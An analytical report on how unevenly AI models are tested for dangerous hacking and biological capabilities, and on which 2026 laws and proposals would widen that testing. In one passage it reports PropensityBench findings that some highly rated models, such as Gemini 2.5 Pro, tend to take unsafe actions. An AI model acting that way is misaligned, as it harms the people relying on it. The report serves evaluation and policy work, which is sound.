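But private series also tend to cover fewer open models. METR's time horizons were among the private tests in the analysis, and METR has published no result for a Chinese model released after November 2025. If the best open model is missing more often from private series than from public ones, the lags estimated from private series will be too long even if nobody trained for the public tests.

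The analysis excluded cases in which an untested model would probably have changed the result. This should reduce the bias from uneven coverage, but it relies on guesses about how models would have performed on tests they were never given. Outside hosts could also bias the estimates, because a host that serves an open model badly will lower the model's score and make its developer appear further behind.

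Missing models do not fully explain why public and private tests give different estimates. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose and eight months behind on CAISI's. Both comparisons used the same open model, so the six-month difference came from the tests and how each organisation ran them. Explaining the rest of the difference would require running the same open and closed models on both kinds of test.

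## What can be concluded about a developer whose models nobody has tested?

A missing result can imply different things depending on why it is missing. If a tester skipped a model because it looked weak, the model is probably weaker than the ones the tester chose. If the tester could not get access, the model may be among the strongest.

| Why there is no result | Example | Reasonable inference |
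|---|---|---|
| The tester judged the model weak | Some older models that METR left off its current suite | Probably less capable in general, but could have an unusual strength |
| Testing cost too much | Claude Opus 4.1 on HAL's website test | Often stronger than the cheaper models the tester did run |
| The tester had no access | Claude Mythos 5.1 at AISI in September 2026 | Possibly among the strongest |
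| The model was too new | Mistral Large 4 in early November 2026 | Probably at least as capable as the developer's previous model |
| The developer had withdrawn the model | Other older models that METR left off its current suite | Little about ability, but few people can still misuse a closed model |
| The tester published nothing | Possibly Microsoft's models at CAISI | Nothing about ability |

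Readers usually have to guess why nobody tested a developer's models. METR, for example, gave only general reasons for leaving older models off its current suite. Neither Cohere nor xAI has a result on that suite. Weak models are a plausible explanation for Cohere's missing result but a poor one for xAI's, so readers should worry more about xAI's.

### Missing not at random

Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything else they know. Other gaps do less harm. If METR loses some results because a server fails, the remaining results are still a fair sample. If a tester has time for only a third of the models with low general scores and picks them at random, their results are a fair guide to the other low-scoring models.

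Gaps caused by limited access are often not random in this sense. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI, presumably because the models were good at hacking. AISI stood to lose the scores of the models most likely to do well. The average of its remaining scores would have been too low, and AISI could not have worked out from those scores by how much.

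An invented example shows how much the reason matters. Suppose one model in ten has crossed some danger level. Testers skip 90% of the models below that level because they look weak, but only 20% of those above it. The chance that a skipped model is dangerous is then

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 2%

Now suppose instead that the results are missing because developers withhold 60% of the dangerous models and 10% of the others. The chance that a withheld model is dangerous is

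(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 40%

### Predicting dangerous capabilities from general ones

When nobody has tested a model directly, the obvious substitute is a general capability score. Epoch AI publishes curves that convert a model's score on Epoch's general index into an expected score on each benchmark.

The most direct evidence on hazardous knowledge is old. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared 26 chat models' general ability with their accuracy on questions about biological, chemical and cyber hazards. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used 38 models to test how well several measures predicted scores on six general benchmarks, fitting each prediction to older models and checking it on newer ones.

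| Used for the prediction | Rank correlation with hazard knowledge: biology, chemistry, cyber | Typical error on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| General capability score | 0.88, 0.81, 0.86 | 7 percentage points |
| Chatbot Arena rating (based on users' votes) | – | 8 points |
| Training compute | 0.91, 0.83, 0.86 | 10 points |
| Release date | – | 15 points |

These correlations are high, but knowing about a hazard is much easier than carrying out an attack. The models Ren and colleagues used also ranged from a tiny Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Mistral's much larger Mixtral 8x22B. Almost any test will rank models that far apart in the same order. Among models of similar ability, the correlation will be weaker. If the relationship is roughly linear, it becomes

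r′ = ru ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the correlation among all the models and u is the narrower group's spread in general ability as a share of the full spread. With r = 0.86 and a group a third as spread out, r′ is about 0.49. A general score can therefore separate a leading model from a very weak one and still be a poor guide to which of two leading developers has the better hacker.

Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own comparison of benchmarks, in which the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It grouped the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so the figure does not show how well any of them predicts hacking or biology. The general index had a median correlation of 0.90 with individual benchmarks, but the correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, and those benchmarks are inputs to the index.

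General scores also predict METR's time horizons fairly well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind Epoch AI's index. According to one reader's notes on the paper, the method's capability score explained about 75% of the variation in time horizons, while single benchmarks explained a median of 62%. The difference is uncertain because no single benchmark had more than 13 models in common with METR's data.

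Estimating a recent model's hacking ability from its other benchmark scores or from the trend can produce large errors. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were nearly level on CAISI's other benchmarks but about seven points apart on its cyber benchmark. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the cyber trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, so a forecast based on the trend would have badly underestimated it.

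How a tester runs a model can matter even more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-Bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public scaffold. That difference is about four times the typical error in predicting a score from general capability.

General ability is a much worse guide to a model's behaviour and safeguards than to its knowledge. *PropensityBench* (2025) found only a weak correlation between a model's general rating and its tendency to take unsafe actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and one of the strongest tendencies to act unsafely, while Claude 4 Sonnet was also highly rated but behaved much more safely. *FUSE* (2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological misuse and found that models with comparable knowledge had very different defences. A reader might reasonably guess an untested model's knowledge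 from its general score, but not how easily someone could misuse it.

### Training compute

In Ren and colleagues' study, training compute predicted hazard knowledge about as well as general ability did. Using compute has the advantage that nobody has to run the model, but Pimpale and colleagues abandoned it for their forecasts of frontier models because most developers no longer publish the figure. In a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an Epoch AI staff member said that compute data were much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones. The staff member also said that the index's coverage of smaller models was "spottier" because Epoch AI gives priority to the frontier. So compute data and general-ability scores may also be sparse for a developer that the dangerous-capability testers miss.

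Pimpale and colleagues' compute figures also cover only the first stage of training. They leave out later reinforcement learning and the computation a model uses while answering. Both have become more important since, so two models with the same figure could now differ greatly in ability.

### Developers' own reports

A developer's report is most useful when it gives a score on an outsider's test that competitors have also used. For example, on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks, Meta reported 0% for Muse Spark and Google reported 0% for Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic reported 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. Epoch AI checked with Irregular that different companies' scores were comparable.

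This score is valuable because Meta has no named cyber result from METR, CAISI or AISI. It also shows the risk of inferring hacking ability from general ability, since Muse Spark was only about two months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's general index. But a zero does not show how far a model is from succeeding. Closed models had begun solving these challenges only in early 2026, and Meta released Muse Spark in April, so Meta could have been anywhere from a few months to years behind in hacking.

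Reports that give a risk rating without comparable scores are harder to use. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) introduces the company's first open-weight model and rates its biological-weapons risk as "Limited" relative to existing open-weight models. That rating depends on what is known about those other models, few of which outsiders have tested for biological risk. Reflection AI also reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but this figure applies only to the model as released, not to altered copies.

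Reflection AI commissioned a cyber evaluation from Irregular and several tests from the security company Gray Swan. Commissioned tests are better evidence than a developer's unsupported assurance, even though the developer publishes the results.

Even a developer's claim that a model stayed below its danger level can be impossible to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised one company's policy for naming benchmarks for biology and hacking but no scores that would trigger stronger protections. A company with such a policy can decide what counts as dangerous after seeing the results.

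### Testing only part of a benchmark

A tester with limited time or money can run some of a benchmark's tasks and estimate the results for the rest. CAISI did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which has 285 hacking challenges. Other models' results show how hard each challenge is, so CAISI could estimate V4 Pro's ability from the challenges it attempted and use the one-parameter statistical model to calculate its chance of solving each of the others. The combined score was 32%.

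CAISI did not say how many challenges V4 Pro attempted or give a margin of error for this score. If it had attempted 60 chosen at random, a simple average would have had a margin of about 10 points either way. The statistical model should reduce that margin because it accounts for each challenge's difficulty. V4 Pro would still be behind Opus 4.6, which scored 46%.

Researchers have found that small samples of questions can work well, though less reliably for some kinds of test. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes a 2025 study that reduced six benchmarks to less than 3% of their 28,632 questions. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026) used the same one-parameter model to predict full scores from a few answers. It left the target model's whole family out of the earlier data, which is close to the problem of testing a new developer. The method worked well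 for law, medicine and mathematics, but did substantially worse than every other method on a translation benchmark.

One possible reason is that a translation is rarely just right or wrong. Cyber ranges also give partial credit, so the method may work less well there. The method could also mislead a tester if a developer's model has uneven skills, for example if it is good at attacking websites but poor at breaking encryption.

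A partial test still requires access to the model. It could help with a model like Claude Opus 4.1, which HAL skipped because of cost, but not with one that a developer withholds.

### Eight untested developers

Small risks can add up when many developers are untested. Assume that eight untested developers each have a 5% chance of having crossed some danger level, and that their chances are independent. The probability that at least one has crossed it is

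1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

The 5% is an assumption for illustration. At 1% each, the total would be about 8%, and at 10% each, it would be 57%.

Developers' models are also probably not independent of one another, because developers read the same research, can build on the same open-weight models and may train on the outputs of the same leading model. If a new training method makes dangerous hacking much easier, several developers could cross the level at about the same time.

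To see the effect, suppose there is a 10% chance that such a method is available. If it is, each developer has a 32% chance of having crossed the level, and if it is not, each has a 2% chance. Each developer's overall chance is still 5%, because 0.1 × 0.32 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.05. The chance that at least one has crossed is now

0.1 × (1 − 0.68⁸) + 0.9 × (1 − 0.98⁸) ≈ 23%

| How the developers' chances are related | At least one has crossed | Three or more have crossed |
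|---|---|---|
| At most one can cross | 40% | 0% |
| Independent | 34% | 0.6% |
| Shared training method | 23% | 5% |
| All cross together or none does | 5% | 5% |

Correlation makes it less likely that at least one of them has crossed the level, but much more likely that several have. The expected number is 0.4 developers in all four cases. If each developer has a 5% chance of having crossed the level, the probability that at least one has is between 5% and 40%, whatever the correlation.

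Correlation also makes a single test more informative. In the shared-method example, if a tester finds that one of the eight has crossed the level, the chance for each of the others rises from 5% to about 21%. If the tester finds that it has not, the others' chances fall only to about 4%. A tester that gets an alarming result from a developer it had not tested before therefore has good reason to test similar developers quickly.

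### Does dangerous capability sit with two or three American companies?

The tests support the narrower claim that American models had the highest measured hacking ability in mid-2026. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview outperformed GLM-5.2 in CAISI's July comparison, though CAISI named no models from other American companies. The leading American models were also well ahead of Kimi K3.

A company can be well behind the leaders and still have a dangerous model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated company network once in ten attempts, and CAISI and AISI concluded that solving this range was "no longer exclusive to a small set of models". Moonshot had reached a dangerous level by July if completing the range counts as dangerous, but not if the standard is a working browser attack on ExploitBench. The number of developers with dangerous models therefore depends on where the level is set, and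 anyone who puts that number at two or three needs to specify the level.

The claim also assumes that untested companies are below the level. If ten companies have crossed it and testers examine only three of them, all the confirmed cases will come from those three, however dangerous the other seven are. OpenAI and Anthropic have the most published tests, so they would have a larger number of alarming results than their competitors even if all the companies' models were equally capable.

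I don't think uneven testing explains the whole pattern. General indexes cover many more developers and also put Anthropic's and OpenAI's models at or near the top. Meta and Google reported scores of zero on CyScenarioBench, which is further evidence that both companies were behind in hacking when they released those models. I'm less confident about xAI, because its recent models have no published results on these attack tests.

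METR, CAISI and AISI do not appear to have stated the claim as a finding. It matters more as an assumption behind policy. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), by the think tank IAPS, urges policymakers to treat Mythos as a national security risk and describes how Anthropic limited the model to a few large technology companies. Such a restriction gives defenders extra time only if attackers cannot get an equally capable model elsewhere. IAPS does not assume that attackers will never get one, since it also warns that AI hacking ability is growing more broadly.

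The testers and Anthropic expect any concentration to be temporary. AISI thought developers would probably build more models with Mythos Preview's abilities, and Anthropic expected those abilities to become more widely available. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the cyber trend in April, the trend would have caught up around November 2026. Z.ai may have come close sooner, since GLM-5.3 produced working attacks almost as often as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's August tests.

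All of this evidence is about hacking. The main testers have published no comparable scores by developer for biological weapons, so nobody can tell from their results whether the ability is concentrated in two companies or spread across ten.

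## Which laws and proposals would widen coverage, and whom would they still miss?

The American laws passed in 2026 will mostly lead to audits of companies' procedures, which don't produce scores that readers can compare. The EU can require a developer to hand over a model for testing, but it does not have to publish the results. Some proposals go further, especially for Chinese open-weight models, but none gives outsiders a reliable way to test a closed model sold only in China.

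### Audits and capability tests

An auditor of procedures checks whether a company did what it promised. Because developers choose their own tests and danger levels, two companies can pass an audit without anyone learning which model is better at hacking. To find out, a tester has to give both models the same tasks under the same conditions.

An audit can still catch a developer that skipped a promised test or ran it badly. When METR reviewed Amazon's records, for example, it noticed that filters were on during some of the simulated scenarios.

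### Legal powers in the EU and Britain

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can test one of these models if the developer's documents don't show whether it complies. It can also test the most capable models to investigate "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale harms.

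The AI Office can demand access through an API or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act sets no testing fee, so the EU presumably pays.

These powers cover any model offered in the EU, wherever its developer is based, so they apply to OpenAI and Mistral, and to Moonshot if it offers its models there. The AI Office could also download Moonshot's published weights and test them without the company's help.

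The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Many large open-weight models use only a small share of their parameters at a time. One that used 50 billion and trained on 30 trillion tokens would need

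6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

That is just under the threshold, even if the model had a trillion parameters in total. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but it doesn't have to.

The AI Office could use its powers to build a public test series, but it has no duty to run the same tests on every developer's models. It could instead investigate one company at a time and keep the findings confidential.

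The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, may do more for independent testers. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have outside evaluators test models with systemic risk, unless a model is as safe as one already assessed or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. They also agree that, after release, they will give outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and will not take legal action against evaluators who follow the rules.

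Amazon, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code in 2025, and the main testers have published little or nothing on any of them. But the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so Cohere's and IBM's smaller models may fall outside it. Each company also picks its own evaluators. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was among the early signatories.

Britain has no comparable law. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of a legal power to access models among ten gaps in the country's safeguards. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent checks of safety claims and block a release. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety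 and Security*, AISI would supply technical evidence. Such a law would make AISI's access depend less on the goodwill of companies and the White House.

### Illinois and California

Illinois has the first American law that requires outside audits of large AI developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The annual audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. They apply to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Each developer must hire its own auditor.

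The Illinois statute calls for "an independent audit of compliance", as quoted by DLA Piper (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has met its obligations under the Act and whether its internal controls work. The law also sets rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Readers will therefore learn something about each company's procedures, but probably not how its models score on hacking tests.

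A less prominent part of the law could help more with coverage. A developer that deploys a new or substantially changed frontier model must publish a report that includes how much outside evaluators were involved, if at all, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). This should make it easier to tell a model that no outsider has tested from one whose results are private, but a developer can comply by disclosing that no outsider took part.

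OpenAI easily passes the revenue threshold. Mistral and Moonshot will have to be audited only if they pass it too, and a company that first passes it in 2028 would presumably have its first audit in 2029. The threshold spares small companies the expense of an audit, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous an open-weight model is, because a developer earns nothing from people who download the weights and run them privately.

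California has so far done more to regulate AI auditors than to require audits. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. Neither law appears to require developers to hire an auditor.

On 18 November, California Governor Gavin Newsom released an expert panel's recommendations that the state set baseline standards and require independent safety testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The panel also wants California to license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

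Assigning auditors would address a weakness in the Illinois law, which lets a developer replace an auditor it finds too strict. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs". His statement carries some weight because METR's own access depends on such relationships.

The state would get a test series only if its standards specified the same tests for every company and it published the scores. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, but Newsom is leaving office. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has supported funding for CalCompute, a planned public cloud, but that does not commit him to compulsory testing. The panel wants to finance CalCompute with a surcharge on audit fees. If testers could use it, it might cover the cost of running very large open-weight models.

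### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company agrees to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports.

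The outside evaluator is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. This is again an audit of procedures. The quoted clauses do not commit the companies to publishing the results, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or single testing method.

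Meta and Nvidia have almost no published outside results on dangerous capabilities, so an outside evaluator could add considerably to what their boards know, though the public may learn nothing. Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral did not sign. The companies that signed agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and could use those meetings to choose common tests.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to hosting them without waiting for competitors. ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

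Embedded evaluators could examine models that a company uses internally and never sells, which almost no other measure would cover. But the two companies that made these pledges already have the most published results, so the pledges add testing at developers already covered and don't extend it to new ones. Readers could compare the two companies only if the evaluators ran the same tests at both and were allowed to publish the results.

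### A risk assessment within 72 hours

*Red Lines* (Daniel Remler, 2026) proposes that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment of each major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. Remler is a former State Department official at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. Major releases would include new model families and upgrades such as DeepSeek's R1-0528. The department would announce in advance which developers and systems it planned to cover, so readers would notice if a result were missing.

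Remler wants standardised tests to make scores comparable, and at least $10–20 million a year for CAISI to run them. CAISI's whole budget was $10 million, according to the Associated Press. If the seven developers he names each made a major release every two months, CAISI would need to publish 42 assessments a year. It published six reports on Chinese models between September 2025 and September 2026. The new money would provide $240,000 to $480,000 per assessment, which should be enough to cover a short evaluation's computing and staff costs.

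Three days is very little time, though. CAISI needed about three weeks for GLM-5.2, and its one-week assessment of Kimi K3 covered only selected cyber tests. A three-day assessment could include short tasks and known jailbreaks, but the long attacks on which Chinese models have done worst would probably have to wait. Remler argues that even a preliminary assessment is better than none. This is reasonable if CAISI later adds the slower tests, but without them a low early score could give false reassurance.

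Remler's minimum set of tests is also weak on dangerous capabilities. He says the assessments should cover capabilities, but the three tests he requires are for hijacking, jailbreaking and censorship. He would leave the most sensitive questions, including biological weapons design, to a classified programme at the national laboratories, which would give the public unclassified summaries and risk ratings. The most rigorous studies of how AI might help make biological weapons have left out Chinese models, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), a Chinese translation of part of the report.

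The translation and the original differ on which developers the rule would cover. Both list Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The original's summary adds Baidu, while the translation adds ByteDance. Neither version includes Xiaomi or StepFun.

Another of Remler's recommendations could reach those smaller developers. He wants federal guidelines under which American companies would test Chinese models and publish the results before hosting them. Any Chinese open-weight model that an American cloud company wanted to offer would then get a published result, whether or not CAISI considered it a leading model. The hosts would probably pay for the tests, and their scores would be comparable only if the guidelines specified the tests in detail.

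Remler also argues that governments should measure what Chinese models can do, rather than how far they trail American ones. A recent case supports him. DeepSeek was well behind the frontier in CAISI's tests, but the House Committee on Homeland Security cites public reports that an attacker who breached several large South Korean banks used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Remler's argument also applies to Mistral's open-weight models, but his proposals leave them out.

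He wants to help the United States compete with China. In August he wrote for CNAS (2026) that the country should "go on offense against China's AI developers". A tester with the same aim would need to publish its methods to persuade anyone outside the United States of its findings.

### The House report and open-weight models

The *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) by the House Select Committee on China and the Homeland Security Committee, released on 20 November, is mainly about reducing American dependence on Chinese models. It makes 12 recommendations, including a limit on the use of federal grants, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Federal agencies and contractors would have to stop using Chinese models, and critical infrastructure operators would have to remove them from sensitive functions. The report also recommends sharing information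 about threats and penalising the illicit extraction of American models' capabilities.

The recommendation most relevant to testing, quoted in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), is for an American open-weight initiative with public computing power and "shared evaluation infrastructure". This could give developers such as Nvidia common tests and lower their costs. It would add Chinese models to a test series only if the organisers let outsiders use the same tests.

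A ban could even reduce coverage, since the government would have less reason to test models that its agencies cannot use, though private companies would still use them. Uren reports that 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. He also calls the House report "a bit handwavy" about the specific risks. Better testing would help clarify those risks.

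The Trump administration's voluntary safety review appears to exclude open-weight models, according to *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was closed, but Meta planned to release the weights of version 1.2. If the review does exclude open-weight models, version 1.2 would get less scrutiny than version 1.1, even though anyone could download it.

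Testing an open-weight model's capabilities is useful even if users can remove its safeguards, because its hacking ability remains in the weights after someone removes its refusals. Defenders of the exemption often argue that users can strip the safeguards within minutes, but that objection applies only to tests of safeguards. MacCarthy gives a weaker answer to it, that people can remove closed models' safeguards too.

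MacCarthy proposes making safety review a condition of selling any model in the United States, whether open or closed, foreign or domestic. This would cover Mistral and Moonshot as well as OpenAI.

### Test credits, legal protection and retired models

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund independent evaluators. The federation says safety claims still rely "entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on vendors they choose. That overlooks METR's time-horizon measurements and CAISI's work on Chinese models, but it fairly describes many releases. A common fund could pay to test models whose developers offer no free credits, such as the Claude model that HAL skipped because of its cost.

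The EU code has the clearest legal protection for outside researchers. California's panel would extend whistleblower protection to contractors, which might help embedded evaluators who find a problem. The extension might not protect an outsider whose account a developer closes for asking about weapons.

None of these measures appears to guarantee testers access to retired models, though a regulator could require developers to allow short reruns.

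### Who would remain untested

The table applies the main measures to four cases. "Reached" means the measure would lead to an outside audit or test, which may not produce a public score.

| Measure | OpenAI | Mistral | Moonshot | Closed model sold only in China | Comparable public scores? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Reached if the EU chooses | Reached if the EU chooses | Same, if offered in the EU | Missed | Not required |
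| Illinois audits (from 2028) | Reached | Only above $500 million in revenue | Only above $500 million in revenue | Probably missed | No |
| California's 2026 laws | No required audit | No required audit | No required audit | Missed | No |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Reached | Missed | Missed | Missed | No |
| Embedded evaluators (pledged) | Reached | Missed | Missed | Missed | Not promised |
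| California panel (proposed) | Reached | Probably, if it sells there | Probably, if it sells there | Missed | Depends on the standards |
| UK regulator (proposed) | Probably reached | Probably reached | Probably reached | Missed | Undecided |
| CNAS 72-hour rule (proposed) | Missed | Missed | Reached | Only if named and accessible | Yes, for the models covered |
| House recommendations (proposed) | Possibly its open-weight models | Missed | Missed | Missed | Undecided |

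OpenAI gains the most outside scrutiny, although it already has more than almost any other developer. Scrutiny of Mistral depends mainly on the EU's willingness to use its powers. Moonshot would get frequent public scores under Remler's plan, but only if the White House let CAISI publish again.

The developer in the fourth case does face an official check in its own country. According to Remler, the Cyberspace Administration of China requires public-facing AI products to pass a security assessment before release. He describes this system as a means of political control, and the agency does not appear to publish scores for how well models can hack.

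Foreign criminals would have trouble getting an account with such a developer, so the missing score matters less for ordinary misuse than it would if the model's weights were open. It matters more for Remler's other concern, that the Chinese state will use these models itself. Western market rules give no leverage over a company that sells nothing in the West. MacCarthy suggests that the United States and China could cooperate on narrow technical risks such as cyberattacks. Such cooperation might allow them to exchange test results. For now, outsiders depend on Chinese testers such as Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has published hacking scores for closed models from Alibaba and ByteDance.
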